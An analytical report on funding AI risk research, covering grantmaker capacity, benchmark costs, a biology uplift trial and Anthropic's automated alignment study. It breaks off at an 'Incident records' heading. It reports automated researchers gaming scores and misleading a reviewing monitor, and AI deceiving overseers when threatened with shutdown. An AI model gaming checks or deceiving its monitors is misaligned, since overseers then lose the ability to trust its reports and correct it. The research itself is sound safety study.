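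The estimated value of the new instruments ranges from $2 trillion to $30 trillion, depending on the details of the decision. The low figure is about 24 times the American climate research programme's total spending from 1990 to 2023. The values are so large because climate damage builds up worldwide over many decades, so avoiding even a small fraction of it by cutting emissions earlier saves a lot of money.

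Chris Hope's *The $10 trillion value of better information about the transient climate response* (2015) reached a similar result with a different method. The transient climate response is the warming at the moment when carbon dioxide has doubled, before the oceans have fully warmed. Using a model that chooses the best path for emissions, Hope found that roughly halving the uncertainty about this number would be worth $10.3 trillion if governments could use the answer by 2020, and $9.7 trillion if they had it by 2030. The ten-year delay reduced the value by only 6%, because governments can adjust emissions repeatedly. If the decisive choice about AI comes only once, and soon, a delay could eliminate the entire value of better information.

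Both estimates assume that governments act on what they learn. In Cooke and Wielicki's calculation, the world cuts emissions as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but governments had strong evidence for decades and emissions kept rising. The calculation also counts the damage avoided without subtracting the cost of the cuts. If there were only one chance in 100 that better data would trigger the cuts, the paper's $2 trillion would shrink to $20 billion, which would still justify a $1 billion satellite.

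There seems to be no published estimate of this type for AI risk research. To make one, researchers would have to specify a measurement, the result that would cause governments or companies to change course, and the harm avoided by changing course sooner. Climate economists could start from measured warming and a rough agreement about the damage. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups differed more than a hundredfold in their estimates of the risk, so the same study would be worth dozens of times more to one group than to the other.

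## Whether more money would buy more understanding

A small field studying an important problem can still have no good way to spend another $100 million this year. The amount it can spend well, called its absorptive capacity, depends on its people, equipment and ideas. Donors expect to give AI safety more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while the number of people in the field has recently grown by about 25% a year.

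### Grantmakers

Few people decide where the donors' money goes. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of 75 staff on AI safety for an expected $1 billion of grants in 2026, or $13 million per person. The figure is $23 million per person if you count only the 43 people on its AI grant teams. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people who work on AI resilience, the programme that covers AI safety, for an expected $250 million, or $83 million per person. Manifund's summer edition listed 70 staff for Coefficient and two for the foundation. The foundation is hiring for 15 roles, but researchers cannot apply to it for money.

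Muehlhauser, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in their first year. If Coefficient hires one fewer person, he writes, that money usually sits in an account for another year. His post is a job advertisement, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But Coefficient had extended the application deadline because too few people applied, and it had closed one of its calls for proposals so that staff could look for founders of new organisations. In September, Coefficient still named staff time as the main limit on its work.

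By mid-October, Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles, according to Manifund. One reason may be that, as Muehlhauser says, Coefficient can take on only so many junior people before it needs more experienced managers.

One commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that grantmakers were the real constraint. He named five organisations, including METR, that he thought could use an extra $10 million. He also said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time advisers, sometimes including him, who move millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same. Muehlhauser replied that an organisation might want money from other donors, might have found new needs since its last grant, or might be waiting for Coefficient's staff to look at it again. It might also be able to use more money well, but not as well as Coefficient's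 other options. This last reason is unrelated to staffing and would mean that returns at some of the best-known organisations are already diminishing.

Other funders have also had trouble distributing money. Schmidt Sciences closed three calls for AI safety proposals between May and August 2026 and had announced no winners by November, although it had promised decisions on two of the calls by the summer. The head of its AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, confusion over a new process delayed decisions, and some applications that its evaluators recommended never received money.

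The best evidence that more grantmakers would help comes from Coefficient's technical safety team. It roughly tripled its staff in a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team estimates that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic in annual spending, the last dollar spent in 2025 would have done less than a third as much good as the last dollar spent in 2024. So the team had probably been missing good projects because it lacked the time to find them, but nobody outside Coefficient has checked the estimate.

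### Researchers and supervisors

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. But many people want to join the field. According to Coefficient's Alexander Berger, MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, admits 4 to 7% of applicants to cohorts of around 100, which implies 1,400 to 2,500 applicants per cohort. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security.

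Those figures don't show how many of the rejected applicants would have become good researchers. Each MATS trainee works under an established researcher, so the programme can't expand much faster than its supply of supervisors. Funders can pay supervisors and hire some away from companies, but newcomers still need years to gain comparable experience.

Established organisations can grow quickly with more money. FAR.AI, a non-profit laboratory in Berkeley, raised over $30 million in commitments during 2025. The press release *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces plans to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a group on technical questions in AI governance and train at least 20 fellows annually. It does not report results from these plans, and even doubling the research staff in a year would be much slower than the growth in donations.

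Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries and buy more computing power. This may be a good use of money, but a budget can then double without the number of researchers doubling. Coefficient also argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years. This argument supports grants that build up the field before donations next increase, even if they produce few findings this year.

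### Unfunded proposals

If money were plentiful everywhere, good proposals would rarely go unfunded. Three recent calls had far more applicants than awards:

| Call | Applications | Passed first review | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | over 800 | 101 | 60 | at most 7.5% |
| grantmaking.ai | 581 | 91 | 33 | 5.7% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | over 100 | not published | 8 | under 8% |

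Applicants to the Alignment Project, the British fund for outside researchers, came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The other two calls, which Manifund describes, were much smaller. grantmaking.ai distributed $1 million, and the Corrigibility Research Fund awarded $132,000 for work on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown.

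A low success rate does not by itself prove that good work went unfunded. The Genesis Mission, the American programme for using AI in science, also accepted under 6% of its applicants. Proposals that reviewers liked but funders turned down are better evidence. At grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 projects and 33 got money. If all 33 were among the 91, 58 endorsed projects got nothing, and funding them at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost $1.8 million. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals. Funding them all at its average grant of about £450,000 would have cost £18 million ($25 million), though its reviewers may have had good reasons to reject some.

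Together that is about $26 million, or 1.4% of what donors expect to give in 2026. So these calls are evidence that money is slow to reach small projects, even though the field has enough to pay for them. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 small grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and then closed. The UK AI Security Institute had promised a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer of 2026. According to the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is now unlikely this year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

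Some grant rounds are turning out larger than planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 recommended $63 million, against an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Lightcone Commons expected to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and now expects about $45 million. The published totals don't show whether the evaluators found more good projects, or the donors offered more money and the evaluators lowered their standards.

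### Access to models and computing

Some useful experiments need very little computing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each training method had about 30 minutes on a single high-end processor, which a university could afford. But a university could not have done another part of the study, in which an AI system trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic has that version.

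Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, which helped the laboratory keep the specialists who later investigated the breach of Hugging Face. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Donors paid for the expertise, but OpenAI decided whether to let the investigators in, so more grants would not have extended their visit.

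The UK AI Security Institute has priority access to leading models, and the Alignment Project could offer its grantees computing power and credits for using commercial models. This helps researchers who want to test a model's behaviour, but is less useful to those who need to inspect a model's internal workings, change its training or see a company's incident records.

### Questions clear enough to work on

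Climate scientists could judge their progress by whether the range for climate sensitivity shrank. AI risk research has few targets of that kind.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" research tasks, where experts can agree whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a laboratory experiment implies about a future AI system is a fuzzy one. Researchers who want to make AI more capable can usually train a model, test it and try again. Safety researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to find out whether their methods worked, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests and weaker models.

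This makes money harder to spend well, because funders can't easily tell which lines of research are productive. Muehlhauser reports that Coefficient has received no good applications to fill some important gaps. He wants to see dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement. A funder can describe such a project and look for a founder, but that takes much more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant.

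Some of the missing questions may come from other disciplines. The Alignment Project funds economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how an AI system's incentives change when its designers control what it remembers. It also funds a team at Stanford that is testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the result of training easier to predict. These problems are well defined, but solving them may matter little for the safety of advanced AI.

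### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Even if the field can absorb more money, some of the safety research it pays for may speed up the development of more powerful AI. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. The method made models more likely to follow instructions, and it helped companies turn them into popular products.

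In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. For dozens of language models, they combined results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely the results on each safety benchmark followed that score. Several followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and a benchmark of moral judgement. Tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, followed it much less. More capable models were more dangerous as measured by a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

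If scores on a safety benchmark closely track general capability, a company can present a more powerful model as a safer one, and a donor who pays for better scores may be buying something that companies would have produced anyway. But the correlations between safety and capability scores don't show that safety research makes AI more capable, because both could rise with larger models and more training data. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should concentrate on goals that researchers can separate from general capability.

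Chen and colleagues later showed that safety gains can be separated from capability gains for some failures. They improved safety scores by retraining the same small models rather than using larger ones. They rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but not methods that improved it. Their check therefore protects a model's usefulness but doesn't exclude work that also advances capabilities. Anthropic has published the software, and someone could adapt the procedure to raise capability scores.

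### Money from the companies under study

Much of the money that donors hope for would come from shares in AI companies. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together had about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, all causes together would receive $37 billion a year. Berger told Smith that this would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than a tenth of all American giving. His version assumes both companies go public.

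The annual amount is a product of three numbers:

giving = share of the company × value of the company × percentage given each year

The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI in the company's 2025 restructuring, so each $100 billion change in OpenAI's value changes the foundation's assets by about $26 billion. If the foundation gives away 10% of its assets a year, its annual giving changes by about $2.6 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 1.8% of their company and have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though the pledges are not legally binding. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put those pledges at $37.8 billion when Anthropic was worth $380 billion. Each $100 billion change in Anthropic's value changes that amount by about $10 billion.

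If both companies lost half their value, Ransohoff's $37 billion would fall to $18.5 billion. If their value doubled and donors gave faster, she thinks it could approach $100 billion. Either way, only a small part would go to AI risk research, but 5% of $37 billion would be $1.85 billion, as much as all the donors on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

TNW argues that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for examining AI companies just as the need for this work grew. Whether the need would grow depends on why prices fell. If investors had concluded that AI was less powerful than they thought, the risk would probably be lower too. If prices fell after a serious accident, researchers would lose funding when governments most wanted their advice.

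The field lost a major donor, and the large sums it had expected, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. According to Transformer, donations from Anthropic staff would be safer in one respect, because nobody could reclaim money from legitimately earned shares, even if the company later failed.

Donors may also avoid research that could hurt companies whose shares they own. Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic, which all already fund AI safety, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, though some may since have sold or given away their shares. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, so the field depends on him more than Manifund's list of 13 funders suggests. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of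 refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests.

Some organisations have rules about financial ties to AI companies. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. FAR.AI had published no policy on donations from AI company staff. One of its funders is the AI Safety Fund, whose backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Coefficient has said that by default it will donate its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it doesn't profit from the policies it funds.

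Berger defends philanthropy as a way to build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and says companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Redwood could investigate OpenAI partly because Redwood's main funding came from elsewhere. The conflict of interest also matters more for some kinds of research. Other researchers can test whether a company-funded team's new training method works, but they can't check a study of whether companies should slow down if a donor never funds it.

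### A shortage of political will

Many people say that climate change needs action more than research. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren makes the same argument about AI. She thinks both are mainly policy problems, held back by a lack of political will to use existing remedies. She quotes Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood, who once thought that preventing AI systems from acting against people's intentions would take a deep theoretical discovery. He now thinks "a list of 40 things", none of which seem very hard, would probably remove most of the problem.

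If he is right, another dollar may do more good spent on persuading governments and companies than on research. Dahlgren reports that Shlegeris nevertheless puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40%, and his pessimism makes sense if he expects companies to leave much of the list undone. But his laboratory is expanding its own research, and he said the list would leave some of the problem unsolved. Bowkis and colleagues say that aligning AI systems far more intelligent than people is an unsolved research problem.

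There is also recent evidence that being willing to look for problems isn't enough to find them. After several of its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its checks before release had not detected the risk of such serious misbehaviour.

Research and political will can also affect each other. Cheaper solar panels, partly a product of research, made climate policy easier for governments to adopt. A cheap, reliable test for dangerous behaviour might make AI rules easier to adopt too, but governments might also leave it unused, as they have many climate findings.

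### Present harms

Another objection is that attention to possible catastrophes draws effort away from reducing harm that AI is already causing, such as discrimination, fraud and surveillance. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. Those people became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned participants more. This is good evidence about public opinion after a single exposure, but it doesn't show how legislators divide their time or how universities choose whom to hire, where the two concerns are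 more likely to compete.

AI safety research and research on AI's current harms probably compete less for money than for researchers. Coefficient's other main causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so money it took away from AI safety might well go there instead of to research on algorithmic discrimination. Researchers with the right skills are scarcer, and time they spend studying deception in AI systems can't also go to studying bias. But the two kinds of work overlap. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues tried to reduce include social bias, privacy violations and false claims, all of which affect users now.

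### Whether AI systems can supply the missing labour

If experienced researchers are scarce, AI systems might do some of their work. An August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues is one of the most detailed tests of this idea so far. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten known failures in small language models (about two to seven billion parameters). The failures included deception, obeying jailbreaks, hiding uncertainty, and sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user.

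For each failure, the procedure was:

1. Four AI agents surveyed the research literature.
2. Five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring program, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers.
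4. The researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.
5. All five researchers could see the results and build on them in their next attempt.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

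The researchers had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%.

According to Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers reduced all ten failures, closing 26% to 96% of the gap. On another benchmark the researchers had never seen, the top method beat the original model for every failure. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and did better than the original models in most of the simulated conversations that tested for the same failures.

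Chen and colleagues then compared the results with 30 ideas that 28 human safety researchers proposed for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five automated researchers working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors.

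The comparison favours the automated method in several ways. The people had up to eight hours to write one proposal and could not revise it after seeing how it performed. The automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Anthropic's summary also compares an 85% reduction in the deception gap with 20% for people, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. The automated method did only 20% better than the best of them. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let AI systems search for promising methods, and then refine those methods.

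In a second experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This matters for plans to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise its score on the same type of automated audit used to judge its success, and that audit covered only the ten chosen failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

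Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the system resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt, but a monitor built from the same model as the automated researchers may share their blind spots. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but says this may not be true of later models.

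All ten failures already had public benchmarks and existing research. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on published work. In a single trial without the initial literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The systems were therefore working on well-defined problems that people had prepared for them, whereas a failure nobody has noticed has no benchmark to improve.

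Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, expect the fuzzy tasks to be much harder to automate. They worry that AI systems could make a dangerous successor look safe without intending to deceive anyone. Training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at finding. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not expect. For example, a system might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

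More studies may add little evidence if they all make the same mistake. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if they depend on the same mistaken assumption, all three could miss it 10% of the time. AI systems that do research and have the same training are more likely than separate human teams to make the same mistake, and they can produce far more studies than people have time to check.

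One company's study suggests that automated researchers can already help the field use more money to work on measurable failures. They help less when the hard part is choosing the question or judging whether a system is safe. As they produce more results, the field also needs more people with the experience to check them.

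## What research an AI risk programme would have to do

AI systems can already search for ways to fix a failure that someone has defined and learned to measure. Defining and measuring the failures is harder, and would be most of the work of an AI risk research programme. The programme would need at least seven kinds of research:

- long-running measurement of what AI systems can do and how they behave
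- controlled experiments, both on people who use AI and on the models themselves
- systematic records of incidents
- forecasts that someone scores afterwards
- studies of how well laboratory findings carry over to real use
- social science on the institutions that build and regulate AI, and on their incentives
- independent replication

### Published research priorities

Two published agendas cover much of this research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out the points of broad agreement among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, after a conference in May 2026. *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, sets out the priorities of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

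| Kind of work | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | UK AISI agenda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running measurement | New benchmarks; metrics for how far AI automates AI research | Tests before and after a model's release; data on who uses AI and how |
| Controlled experiments | Studies of how much AI helps people do harm; trials of its effects on mental health | Studies of persuasion; planned studies of unskilled people attempting cyberattack tasks |
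| Incident records | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Analysis of how criminals use AI |
| Scored forecasts | Forecasts of progress and social effects, updated as data arrive | Predicting a new model's abilities before testing it |
| Laboratory to real use | Closing the gap between test results and real reliability | Relating test results to real-world risk |
| Institutions and incentives | How companies handle safety internally; policy research is out of scope | How AI affects the economy and essential services |
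| Replication | Secure access for outside auditors | A team that checks the methods of UK AISI and other organisations |

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because the two agendas are not independent. The previous edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drew on UK AISI's priorities and about a dozen other lists. A document that records broad agreement also tends to leave out what its contributors dispute.

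Researchers differ on whether AI safety mainly lacks methods or incentives to use them. UK AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes that gap as growing fast and presents technical research as the response. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues agree that new methods are necessary, but say existing ones could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. The answer depends on the harm, since companies already know how to filter images of child abuse out of training data, but nobody has a proven way to control a highly capable system that tries to escape control.

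The Singapore agenda leaves out policy research, which is a serious gap if incentives are part of the problem. It includes research on why companies fail to apply safeguards they already have, but not on which laws or contracts would get companies to use them.

The agendas also rank harms differently. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put sexual abuse images and damage to users' mental health alongside biological weapons and loss of control. In 2025 UK AISI concentrated on severe, widespread harm and threats to national security, and mentioned abuse images only as an area it was beginning to explore. By that December it reported working with other organisations on the problem, so part of this difference comes from the 14 months between the two documents.

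They also put different weight on the danger that safety research will make AI more capable. One UK AISI team improves the performance of models because a test of a badly equipped model could miss a dangerous ability. The team says its agent had the highest score at the time on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that techniques for supervising very capable AI could help companies build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

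### Measuring AI systems over many years

Keeling could show that carbon dioxide was rising because he kept measuring the same thing in the same way. The nearest equivalent for AI is METR's series on how long a task AI systems can complete, which covers models released since 2019. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, which they call the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation obtains it:

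1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which shows the agent's chance of success falling as tasks get longer.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

A simplified version of the curve is:

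chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 33% chance for a four-hour one.

Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one in which the agent must speed up a program for financial trades by writing special code for graphics processors, without changing what the program does. The task takes a human programmer about eight hours.

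In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But the share of these long tasks with measured human times fell from 6 of 14 to 5 of 31, and METR estimated the times for the rest (METR 2026).

Changing the tasks also changed the results for models that had stayed the same. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The larger task set reduced the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR's new estimate of 320 minutes still has an interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

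METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of the tasks. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The simplified curve shows why. Suppose all 31 long tasks took 16 hours. An agent with a horizon of 32 hours would complete about 21 of them, and an agent with a horizon of 64 hours would complete about 25. The second agent's horizon is twice as long, but it would complete only about four more tasks, a difference that could easily be luck. Telling the two agents apart would require tasks that take people several days or weeks.

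METR doesn't appear to publish what such a task costs to build, but the labour can be estimated. A good task must have no bug or loophole that makes a success or failure misleading, according to METR's *Bounty*, an early call for contributions. Suppose that writing and checking a task takes twice as long as doing it. Suppose also that METR wants three successful attempts by professionals and that two attempts in three succeed, so it must pay for 4.5 attempts on average. Each hour of task length then requires 6.5 hours of skilled work. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its study of automated research, the costs are:

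| Task length | Cost of one task | Cost of 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | $16,000 | $470,000 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | $39,000 | $1.2 million |
| 160 hours (a working month) | $156,000 | $4.7 million |

Even the most expensive set of tasks would cost about 7% of Coefficient Giving's $68 million grant to Epoch AI. Finding people to attempt the tasks would be harder. Timing 30 month-long tasks would take 135 attempts, or more than 11 years of skilled work, and nobody could finish an attempt in much less than a month.

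The set would not stay useful for long either. On METR's figures, horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, AI systems would move from 16-hour to 160-hour tasks in 10 to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* describes a similar pattern across the field, with most benchmarks lasting only months and very good ones perhaps a year or two. Someone therefore has to start building the next set of tasks before the current one looks inadequate, and needs funding that doesn't depend on a new grant each time.

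Epoch AI and METR have since developed MirrorCode, a benchmark that covers much longer programming tasks but no other kinds of work. In April 2026 METR described early results as evidence that AI can already do some coding work that would take people weeks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the narrow range of tasks as an important limitation of the original measure. METR's later checks found similar growth in other fields, but the time horizons themselves were very different.

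A long record also requires access to old models. When METR changed its tasks, it re-measured only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A climate scientist who doubts an old satellite reading can go back to the raw data, but outside researchers can't rerun a test on a model that a company has withdrawn. An archive of retired models that approved researchers could test under secure conditions would solve this problem, but it would have to start before companies withdraw more models.

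The horizon measures what models can do, but there seems to be no series of comparable length on how often they deceive their users, cheat on tests or try to avoid supervision. Building one would mean testing every important new model in the same set of situations, and keeping some of those situations secret so that developers can't train for them.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

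Tests of a model on its own can't show what people will manage to do with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety filters were off.

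The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. They received training only in safety and basic use of AI, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

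Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who did not have AI (6.6%). With so few completions, the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier.

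Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a moderate reduction in the chance of success, but makes a very large increase unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

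The trial was too small because almost everyone found the work harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. How many people would a trial need if the true gain in completion were 1.4-fold, from 6.6% to 9.2%? The standard formula for the number in each group is:

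n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.0839) ÷ 0.0264² ≈ 1,640

The exact test that Hong and colleagues used needs slightly more people than this formula allows, which raises the figure to about 1,700 per group. Looking only for an improvement, as they did, would reduce it to about 1,370. The number depends mostly on the size of the gain:

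| True gain from 6.6% | Completion rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 7.9% | 6,200 |
| 1.4-fold | 9.2% | 1,700 |
| 2-fold | 13.2% | 350 |
| 3-fold | 19.8% | 120 |

With about 76 people per group, the trial could have missed even a tripling.

Hong and colleagues don't give the cost of their trial. At an assumed $25 an hour, paying 153 people for the 37 sessions they attended on average would cost about $570,000. If staff, laboratory space and materials cost twice that, the total would be $1.7 million. On the same assumptions, a trial with 3,400 people would cost about $38 million. That is 2% of what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026, but far more than small grant programmes can pay. UK AISI's Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project from a £5 million total, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security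 research*. Its largest grant would cover about a sixth of the original trial's estimated cost.

Time is a bigger obstacle. The same laboratory would need 22 rounds of eight weeks to test 3,400 people, or almost three and a half years. Ten laboratories could do it in about six months. If publication took another six months, as it did for Hong and colleagues, the results would still be about a year old when published. The available models changed even during their eight-week trial, with participants getting access to GPT-5 after six weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week.

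Researchers could get useful answers sooner by choosing an outcome that more people reach. They would need only about 215 people per group to detect a difference like the one in cell culture. They could also record how far each participant gets. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. But completing an early step is weaker evidence of danger than producing a finished virus, because someone who learns to grow cells may still fail at everything that follows.

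Another option is an AI version of the "platform trials" that medical researchers sometimes run, in which they add new treatments to a continuing experiment and compare them with a shared control group. Each important new model would get its own group, and the internet-only group would be the control for several models. Results would appear every few months, and the laboratories and staff would already be in place.

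Hong and colleagues gave people a fully equipped laboratory and paid them to attend, so their trial couldn't measure whether AI leads more people to try in the first place or helps them obtain equipment. But their results do show that written tests can give an exaggerated impression of how much AI helps people in the laboratory. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues note that AI outperforms experts with doctorates on some virology tests, but people in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

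### Experiments on the models themselves

Experiments on models are much easier to run, because researchers can repeat the same situation thousands of times and change one detail. If a model deceives its supervisor when told it will be shut down, they can remove the threat and see whether the deception stops. Summerfield and colleagues complained that research on AI scheming often lacks such controls, so part of what the field needs is standard experimental practice.

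An AI risk programme would also need access to the largest models. To find out whether a behaviour comes from a particular stage of training, researchers have to train the model both with and without that stage. Outsiders can do this with small open models, but for the largest ones they would need a developer to run the comparison or let them run it.

UK AISI has used a game to test both models and people. One player questions another by chat and tries to work out whether the other is lying. Either player can be a person or an AI. Repeating the game with different pairings shows how well AI deceives people, without exposing anyone to real harm. The game doesn't show whether a model would try to deceive people without being asked.

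### Incident records

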